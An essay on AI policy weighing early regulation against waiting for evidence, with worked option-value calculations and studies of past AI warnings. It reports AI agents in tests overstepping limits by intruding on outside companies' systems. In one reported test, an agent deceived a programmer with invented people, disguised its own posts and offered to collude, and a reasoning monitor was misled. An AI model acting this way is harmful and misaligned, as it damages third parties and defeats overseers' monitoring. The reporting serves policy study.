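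This reasoning gives a government a good argument against regulating a new technology early, because laws are hard to undo. Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory systems are often "stickier" than people expect. The rules that the US Congress passed for home taping in 1992 were mostly obsolete almost at once, because people could copy music on personal computers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the world's best models and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed a new law to change the $100 million threshold.

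But harm can be irreversible too. The OECD makes the general point that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be impossible to recover. Nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or revive someone who died because a hospital's computers failed. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always doing nothing. A legislature can make a rule easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, or by letting an agency update its definitions, as Winter and Bullock recommend.

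Option value also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about the land. That assumption held for the asteroid, which astronomers could watch whether or not anybody built a spacecraft. It often fails for AI because developers hold most of the evidence, as OpenAI did after the July break-in, so a government that waits without requiring reports may learn little.

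Someone who wants better evidence therefore has a reason to support the measures that produce it. In response to calls for more information before regulation, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the government should start collecting it immediately. For example, the government could ask developers what they spend on cybersecurity and require them to report serious incidents to outside reviewers. However, people also learn by using a technology, and a ban on releasing new models would cut off that source of evidence.

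### When waiting pays

Suppose preparing for a danger costs 10 units of money. The danger has a 0.2 probability of being real, and if it is, the preparations avert a loss of 80. Preparing now is then worth 0.2 × 80 − 10 = 6 on average, even though the money is wasted four times out of five.

A body that waits spends the 10 only if evidence confirms the danger before the harm arrives, in which case it gains a net 70. The expected value of waiting is therefore 14 (0.2 × 70) multiplied by the chance that the evidence comes in time. If the evidence were certain to come in time, waiting would be worth more than twice as much as preparing now.

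To find that chance, let *q* be the yearly chance of harm if the danger is real, and *r* the yearly chance that evidence settles the question. Assume that any harm comes first in each year. The evidence then arrives in time during the first year with probability (1 − *q*)*r*. With probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), neither the harm nor the evidence arrives, and the next year starts from the same position. Over all years, the chance that the evidence comes first is

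(1 − *q*)*r* / (1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)).

Suppose *q* is 0.3. If *r* is 0.8, the evidence comes first about 65 percent of the time and waiting is worth 9.1, so waiting is better. If *r* is 0.2, the evidence comes first 32 percent of the time and waiting is worth 4.5, so preparing now is better. The two choices are equally good when *r* is about 0.32.

The value of waiting depends on how much the evidence is likely to settle in time to inform the decision. Two officials who agree about the danger and the cost could still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects an answer next year and the other doesn't.

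Waiting is also harder to justify when preparations are cheap, because a government saves little by finding out that it didn't need them. If the preparations cost 6 instead of 10, preparing now is worth 10, while waiting is worth 9.6 even with the faster evidence.

The example assumes that the evidence is never wrong, that everyone accepts it, and that preparation works perfectly, takes effect at once and costs the same if delayed. It also assumes that a real danger has the same chance of causing harm every year, and that averting a loss in ten years is worth as much as averting one tomorrow. Waiting is worth less if people can dispute the evidence, and more if engineers will know how to build better defences next year.

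### How long preparation takes

The worked example leaves out lead time. Winter and Bullock argue that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and design lawful powers. How much lead time matters depends on how soon the harm could come. The table repeats the example with a lead time of one year, and with a danger that can't cause harm until next year.

| Situation | Prepare now | Wait, with *r* = 0.8 | Wait, with *r* = 0.2 |
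|---|---|---|---|
| Harm possible this year, no lead time | 6 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Harm possible this year, one-year lead time | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Harm possible from next year, no lead time | 6 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Harm possible from next year, one-year lead time | 6 | 8.6 | 4.2 |

If harm could come this year, preparing now is much less worthwhile, because a real danger has a 30 percent chance of causing harm before the preparations are ready. Waiting is then the better choice, even if evidence arrives slowly. A government in this position should look for a quicker measure, such as disconnecting a vulnerable system, before it spends money on a slow one.

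If the danger is still a year away, lead time can instead favor preparing now. With slow evidence and no lead time, waiting is slightly better than preparing now, 6.4 against 6. With a one-year lead time, preparations that start now are still ready when the danger begins, but waiting falls to 4.2. Many people who worry about AI believe they are in this situation, with systems that can't yet cause a catastrophe but are improving quickly.

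The table compares only two plans, preparing now and waiting for proof. In its third row, where evidence comes slowly, a government would do better than either by waiting one year and then preparing unless the evidence had shown that there was no danger. That plan is worth 7.6. A government can also start the slow part of the preparation early and hold back the part that carries a risk, as it could have done with the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

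Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy AI rules for now while building the capacity to write and enforce them later. They point out that some of the first steps would be light. For example, a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden would in effect have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

They also say that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on this capacity, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would repay the cost. That goes too far, because the same reasoning would justify any project that someone could connect to AI, including two that worked against each other. A government also has a limited number of experts to assign. Officials have to ask what a particular project would change, even when the danger is very large.

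### AI warnings that did not come true, or not yet

The hardest number in the example to justify is the probability that the danger is real. If an official lowered it from 20 percent to 10, preparing now would lose 2 on average, and waiting would be better however slowly the evidence came. Sceptics can point to AI warnings that have been followed by little harm, as well as to the false alarms in other fields.

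In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, while some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full one that November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

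OpenAI's warning was wrong about GPT-2, but AI-written spam did become common after better models appeared. Restricting the model was also a fairly sensible precaution. OpenAI spent the nine months of the restriction looking for misuse and lifted it when it found little.

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) caused a bigger alarm before the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. In December, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on 78 election deepfakes and concluded in its title that "Political Misinformation is not an AI Problem" (listed in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays). About half of the deepfakes involved no attempt to deceive, and people could have produced much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

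The flood of deception that many people expected in 2024 did not arrive, though there was some deception. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote. Within weeks, the US communications regulator declared that existing law already prohibited unsolicited calls with AI-generated voices. The 78 cases include only fakes that somebody noticed, and they are weak evidence of what better tools will do in later elections.

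The third warning, that chatbots could help people without scientific training make a dangerous virus, is still unproven. Researchers have worried about this for several years because AI models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help such people in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other half access to only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

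Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the other group.

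So few people succeeded that the comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, at the low rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

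Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI makes people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

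The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn most beginners into virologists within two months, but weaker evidence about what a determined person could do with more time. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and having to do so would have made success harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

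The trial also shows that evidence about AI can lag behind the models. It ended in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had released newer models. Tests of AI therefore have to be repeated as models improve, whereas the worked example assumed that evidence settles a question for good, as it did for the asteroid. A government that wants to rely on such evidence needs people and laboratories ready to produce it, and setting those up is a form of preparation.

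These three cases give officials a reason to distrust confident predictions of what the next model will do. But they concern fake text, fake recordings and novices in a laboratory, so they provide little evidence about agents that leave a sandbox. The wider dispute over standards of evidence includes how much a failed warning in one area should lower trust in warnings about another.

### Strengthening defences instead of restricting AI

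Kapoor and Narayanan have a better argument against early restrictions than pointing to failed predictions. They make it most recently in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and perhaps biological attacks. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) took up their claim that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. As they read him, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks the dangers could justify stopping companies from releasing some models.

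They call a government measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, puts the burden on companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification they want. They mainly object to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. This approach worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable ingredient that is hard to get, and they say models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

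Restrictions on releases would therefore gain a few months. To gain more, a government would have to license new models, restrict open ones and perhaps control where researchers could move, and it might have to do the same for the next powerful technology. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train a model, the defence could fail at once. Helen Toner is more worried about misuse, which she agrees could be catastrophic, but in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she too thinks strict controls would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

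Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When the internet let malicious programs spread around the world, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and repaired it faster. Researchers published tools that found flaws far faster than any person could, and defenders made good use of them. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but later gave up, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

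The history of computer security supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument up to a point. They admit that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites, and that the transition to AI won't be smooth either. Most victims of those attacks could recover and improve their defences. A society can't learn from its mistakes in the same way if the first successful attack is a deadly epidemic. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to obtain. The laboratory trial partly supports their point about skill, since nearly all the novices failed with or without AI.

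A delay of a few months may also be more valuable than they suggest. If a hospital needs three months to repair its systems, delaying the release of a dangerous hacking model by three months could give it time to finish. They accept a version of this point, since they think government testing before a release could give defenders time to prepare.

They advise governments to start preparing now. They want trusted experts to use AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond tech companies' products. To reduce the risk of biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Their 2025 essay also calls for early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers,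 and it treats producing evidence as a goal of policy.

They call the government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame ordinary political failure, since resilience measures need money from legislatures and cooperation between agencies. They also warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience now may later have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. That gives people who dislike heavy regulation a reason to prepare early.

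Some writers favour waiting more broadly. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* (Hindustan Times, 2026) calls it an illusion that there is "some specific and urgent thing to be done right now" to reduce the long-term risk. It argues that AI is spreading worldwide whatever America does, so America needs its own companies to keep working on it just to understand what is coming. This is a good reason not to stop the companies' research, and the column may be right that no single law would remove the long-term danger. But a hospital that repairs its computers this year is safer next year, whatever happens to AI in the long run.

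### The main reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply to the 2025 essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their coauthors expect AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. They reject the idea that officials can set aside a risk because it is "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor had cited nuclear war as a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree widely about its likelihood too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent.

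They compare the distinction to an argument from early March 2020, when some people expected the coronavirus to keep spreading exponentially and others trusted that the world rarely changes so fast. Anyone who waited for certainty would have acted too late. They admit they could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as Halley's Comet in 1910. They say they ask only that officials use their best estimate and not treat uncertainty about a danger as proof of safety. This advice is sound, but officials still need an estimate of the danger.

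They also argue that people regularly regret acting late on slow problems, such as climate change, government debt and antibiotic resistance. They think sensible steps would be worth taking now even if very powerful AI were decades away. The worked example supports this for measures that are cheap or take a long time to adopt, but less so for an expensive measure that a government could adopt quickly later.

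Their objection to resilience is more serious. Kapoor and Narayanan rely partly on defenders using AI too, but that doesn't help if the defenders' AI is misaligned, because the attackers' and defenders' systems might then both work against the people who run them. The 2025 essay answers that organisations won't trust an AI system with important work until it has behaved well in less important work. For example, if a robot tried to steal paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

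The July break-in partly supports that answer, because the agents misbehaved in a test, before anyone had given them important work. But they still harmed an outside company, weeks after staff had let earlier misuse continue. Testing can filter out bad systems only if the tests are secure and people act on the results.

The two sides still agree on much of what governments should do. The AI Futures Project supports transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says their policy conclusions may be right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so unusual, it would be too dangerous for the West to slow its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

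Disagreement is greatest over whether to spread powerful AI more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and the release of open models, because this lets more people build defences and prevents a few companies from holding too much power. They acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, so here option value favours waiting before a release. The value of waiting depends on whether another developer, perhaps in another country, will publish a similar model a few months later.

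## What evidence would separate warranted scepticism from unwarranted delay?

In 2024, Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced AI models would cause mass casualties. Transformer noted that many of those suddenly calling for "evidence-based policy" were critics of the bill who doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. Some presumably wanted the evidence, while others may just have wanted the bill to fail. Both groups used the same words, so we have to tell them apart by what else they say and do.

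### How much proof should a policy need?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that acts only on existing evidence will overlook certain dangers. Companies publish what suits them. After Bing's chatbot made threats in 2023, Microsoft fixed it but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and those that have not happened yet leave no record. Much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded or employed.

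Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules, because those rules produce evidence.

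"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. For example, governments could make developers register their most capable models, let outsiders assess the risks, document how to shut a model down, and report serious incidents. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, setting up a government institute that studies AI.

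They somewhat understate the drawbacks of process rules. They defend rules that apply only to models above a certain training cost, arguing that a badly chosen threshold merely gives some companies unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. They also invite readers to guess which of three quotations come from critics of AI regulation and which from old opponents of action on tobacco and climate change. The quotations do sound alike, but the people who rightly doubted the 1976 swine flu campaign also wanted better evidence, so the resemblance doesn't show who is right about AI.

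Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They found its proposals too vague to act on and complained that it did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. In 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, published a more specific article in *Science*, which does disclose such ties. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explains that policy should speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He and his *Science* co-authors want developers to disclose how they reduce risks, governments to protect researchers who test models in good faith, and outside testers to examine models before release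 and publish how much time and access they had.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which warned of the "evidence dilemma", makes no specific policy recommendations but describes incident reporting as a way to gather more evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises what AI researchers around the world agree on, says policymakers can help generate evidence by setting up reporting from frontier developers.

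These researchers largely agree on collecting evidence now. They still dispute how much evidence a government needs before it adopts an expensive restriction, such as a limit on releasing models. Someone who asks for more evidence but opposes a duty to report incidents disagrees with both Bommasani and Casper.

### Naming an observation and a date

S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The astronomers who tracked the asteroid 2024 YR4 are a counterexample, because they knew which measurements would settle whether it would hit Earth and roughly when they would have them. We can ask anyone who argues about AI what they would have to see, and by when, to change their mind.

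A prediction helps to decide between the alarmed and sceptical views only if they give it clearly different probabilities. Suppose an official thinks the two views are equally likely. The alarmed view implies a 70 percent chance that an AI agent will break into another outside company by the end of 2027, and the sceptical view implies 10 percent. If it happens, the official should raise the probability of the alarmed view from 50 to 87.5 percent, and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 25 percent. Now suppose the alarmed view implies a 95 percent chance that some model will misbehave in a laboratory, and the sceptical view implies 90 percent. If one does, she should raise the probability of the alarmed view only to about 51 percent.

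Predictions that could test whether scepticism is warranted are hard to find. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. The most useful question they found was whether outside testers would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By their own estimates, learning the answer would close only a small part of the gap.

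People who can't name an observation that would settle the question in the next few years aren't necessarily being evasive. But if no such observation exists, it makes little sense to tell officials to wait for one. Alarmed people have a similar problem if they would treat a year without incidents as proof that AI systems had learned to hide, because then the lack of incidents couldn't count against their view.

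### Holding good news to the same standard

In 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a reassuring conclusion about its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that the company's models had intruded on three organisations, and it encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. One advanced research model had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic said this was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but wanted more testing before being confident (Quartz, 2026).

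Further testing by Anthropic undermined most of the good news. Its researchers restarted the research model from several points in its record, and in most of these reruns it kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers edited its record to make it clearer that the target was real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied on what its models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

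Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, though its newer conclusions need the same scrutiny. It reports that no model in its own incidents tried to hide the evidence or coordinate with other agents. That is reassuring about those incidents, but Anthropic has not yet assessed a separate test of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent running on that model that invented fake people to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise.

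A clean record can also be too short to be good evidence of safety. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without an incident, its true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval (the "rule of three"). A hundred clean runs are compatible with a rate of 3 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out a rate above one in a thousand. Even those runs would reveal little about ordinary use if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

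Stanford HAI suggests checking three things about any claim of AI capability: what exactly the claim is, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. These three checks work equally well for safety claims. For example, a test in which a model behaved safely for a hundred runs doesn't match the broader claim that the model is safe.

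### Does the policy depend on the answer?

Disagreement over whether an AI agent is dangerous in itself or just badly supervised is a poor reason to postpone a measure that makes sense either way. One such measure is keeping hacking tests off the internet, because an agent that got into a hospital's computers would do the same damage in both cases.

The case for other measures depends heavily on who is right. A worldwide halt to frontier development makes sense only if future systems are likely to defeat better precautions and rival countries would comply. The break-in is weak evidence for either condition. An alarmed writer who goes straight from the agreed facts to calling for a halt makes the same mistake as a sceptic who goes from doubts about a halt to doing nothing.

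### Who pays for the missing evidence?

If a government says it lacks evidence, we can check whether it is trying to gather any. Britain partly passes this test. It funds AISI, whose staff test new models and disclosed an embarrassing incident of their own, but it still has no law requiring developers to report their incidents. The United States spends far less on its federal testing centre than Britain spends on AISI.

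Companies can help produce evidence by giving outsiders access. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may look at records from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the outside investigators six days and limited them to a narrow set of dates.

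Much of the evidence that alarmed people cite comes from tests in which the developer has switched off a model's safeguards. Those who want to ban these tests because they are dangerous may have a point, but they have a similar obligation to say where the evidence would come from instead.

What a government does while it waits is also evidence. AISI credits ordinary caution with preventing the worst outcomes in its test. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI recommends such basic security measures to every organisation. They also protect against human criminals, so a government can't blame their absence on uncertainty about AI.

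### How have past forecasts turned out?

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) about AI progress and long-term risks. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts in the relevant fields gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests.

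The best-known forecast on the alarmed side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. They expected the best AI agents to solve 85 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, by mid-2025. The actual figure was about 75 percent. They later graded their predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65 percent as fast as forecast.

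The panels underestimated how fast AI would improve, and *AI 2027* overestimated it. Neither error is much evidence about how dangerous AI is. The institute found no clear relation between the accuracy of participants' near-term forecasts and how much long-term risk they expected. Someone can also be right that a capability is coming but wrong about how soon it will do serious harm, as happened with GPT-2 and the 2024 election deepfakes. It is therefore worth keeping separate records of capability forecasts and harm forecasts, since a sceptic may have a good record on one and a bad record on the other.

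The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel admitted to a different sort of error. He had dismissed a fictional scenario about AI agents as far-fetched, but it drew on real events. The person who described it to him knew about the events but could not yet disclose them. This was close to a blind test of his judgement, because he assessed the story's plausibility without knowing that much of it had happened.

Patel's case is only one example, and people are more likely to hear about a scenario that came true than about the many that didn't. A fairer test would mix real, unpublished incidents with invented ones and ask sceptics and alarmed people to tell them apart. If sceptics kept calling the real ones impossible, they should trust their sense of the absurd less. Alarmed people would have to reconsider their own judgment if they believed all the invented ones.

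### What investigators should count

Much of the dispute concerns how often agents misbehave, and published figures can give very different impressions. In Anthropic's first review, six of about 141,000 runs involved an intrusion, or one in about 23,500. Anthropic later found that its search had missed some records, including a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no others as serious. That makes seven runs, or one in about 69 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. It is more useful to compare runs in which agents had a similar task and a similar chance to get out. Investigators should also count hours, because a short task gives an agent fewer opportunities, and Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

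A second measurement is how often incidents happen under ordinary instructions with the safeguards on. OpenAI's own figures are reassuring, but nobody outside the company has checked them. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation also misled the monitor. Even a very low rate can matter for a popular product. If agents do ten million tasks a day and one in ten million goes badly wrong, that is one incident a day on average.

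To find out whether incidents are getting worse, someone has to set a severity scale before the next one. For example, probing a sandbox could be level one, reaching the internet level two, entering someone else's system level three, and damaging it level four. They would also have to record how hard people looked for incidents. Several developers and testers searched their records in the summer of 2026, so part of the apparent surge in incidents that year comes from the searching.

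Time to detection is easier to compare. AISI's agents began misbehaving on July 25, and its security team noticed three days later. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic found its January incident in August. Shorter delays over the next year would be good evidence that developers are learning to supervise their agents.

Finally, investigators need to check whether repairs last. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about interpreting this real but limited improvement, because the newer models acted only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A developer can also train a model to do well on a scenario the developer already knows, so a new scenario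 run by outsiders is a better check.

### The British test runs

AISI's runs from July 2026 illustrate why such figures need careful reading. To compare two simulated computer networks, the institute let agents based on seven models try to break into them. The table groups the detected unsanctioned actions by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
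| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Overall, 8 percent of runs went wrong, but nearly all the trouble came from Mythos 5. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, although by the rule of three, their combined rate could still be almost 7 percent.

The 19 actions also amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence. AISI says they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The ten runs are also partly dependent on one another, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left on the internet.

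AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking, and had given the agents internet access. The agents didn't have to break out of a sandbox, and AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. Some prompts wrongly implied that there was no solution within the rules. These conditions make the results a poor guide to how often a paying customer's AI assistant will attack strangers. AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

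But the same conditions make the results a fairly good guide to other tests. AISI says that its setup had been common practice for evaluations of this kind, and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test with the filters off. The runs therefore support stricter rules for testing much more strongly than limits on products. The faulty prompts don't explain all the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

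### Applying the tests to the July break-in

A sceptic could argue that the break-in happened because careless engineers ran an artificial test, and that governments should do nothing until an AI system causes serious harm in ordinary use. The first claim has good support. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, many of the exercises may have been impossible, and staff had seen agents misusing the package server weeks earlier.

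The second half fails most of the tests. It doesn't define how much harm would be serious or set a date, and the evidence it requires would appear at the same time as the damage. It relies on OpenAI's unchecked figures for how rarely agents misbehave under ordinary instructions. It also doesn't follow from the first half, since carelessness is a reason to make companies isolate their tests.

A sceptic could avoid unwarranted delay without becoming more worried about AI. She could oppose limits on releasing models unless outside testers find, by the end of 2027, that agents with their safeguards on break into other people's systems above a stated rate. Meanwhile, she could support incident reporting and secure testing, which would give her the data she needs. Her scepticism would then be warranted, even if she later turned out to be wrong.

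An alarmed reading is that the break-in was one of the last warnings before AI systems permanently escape human control, so governments should halt frontier development now. Some of the evidence supports this alarm, since agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway, and similar things happened at Anthropic and AISI.

The forecast in this reading is much less certain. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. The July agents don't refute that, because OpenAI could still shut them down. The claim that the break-in was "one of the last warnings" also has no date, so its supporters could repeat it after every incident. The case for a halt relies on claims about future systems and rival governments that the break-in can't establish.

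An alarmed person can also improve the argument by saying what would make him less worried. He might accept better results in new tests run by outsiders, together with a low incident rate in ordinary use through 2027. He could reasonably object that models may behave well only because they recognise a test, but he should then give more weight to records of ordinary use. Like the sceptic, he would need incident reports to get those records. The two might still disagree about a halt, but they would have a date on which to compare their predictions with what had happened.

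## Can commitments made in advance end the waiting?

Besides setting a date to compare their predictions, the sceptic and the alarmed person could agree now on what a company or government will do if one of the predictions comes true. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready.

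People who disagree about the danger can accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year gets safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than testing. The researchers who wanted AI risks to meet a high standard of evidence in 2024 also asked for a "blueprint" matching possible events to policy responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembled an if-then commitment.

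### How the promise works

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger might be that the model could give a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer would then have to make sure that determined users couldn't get such advice from the model and that terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it.

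Nobody can test for this trigger directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these would probably be little help to someone building a weapon, but one that does well may still be harmless. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the tests show that a model is getting close to the trigger, which means developers will sometimes add safeguards too early.

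A commitment also needs someone to decide whether the event has happened, and a consequence for ignoring it. Karnofsky hopes for outside auditors and eventually regulation, because he doesn't expect voluntary promises to restrain companies when large profits are at stake. The table applies the idea to sandbox escapes.

| Part of the commitment | Example | Cause of waiting that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
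| An observable event | An agent under test reaches another company's servers | People decide afterwards what counts as a warning |
| Someone who decides that it has happened | An outside auditor rules within 14 days | Officials have two incompatible accounts in front of them |
| An action | The regulator inspects the sandbox within a month | Attention fades before anyone has drafted a plan |
| A cost of not acting | The developer can't restart its tests until the inspection is over | Nobody gets much blame for doing nothing |

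The last part gives the developer a strong reason to want the inspection soon. Without it, the regulator could accept that an agent had escaped, agree that an inspection was needed, and still delay the inspection.

Karnofsky warns that if-then commitments don't suit dangers that build up over many small incidents. That is a problem here because much of the case for preparing rests on incidents that look minor individually. A government could instead commit to act after a set number of incidents, such as four independent intrusions, but it would need rules to decide which incidents are independent.

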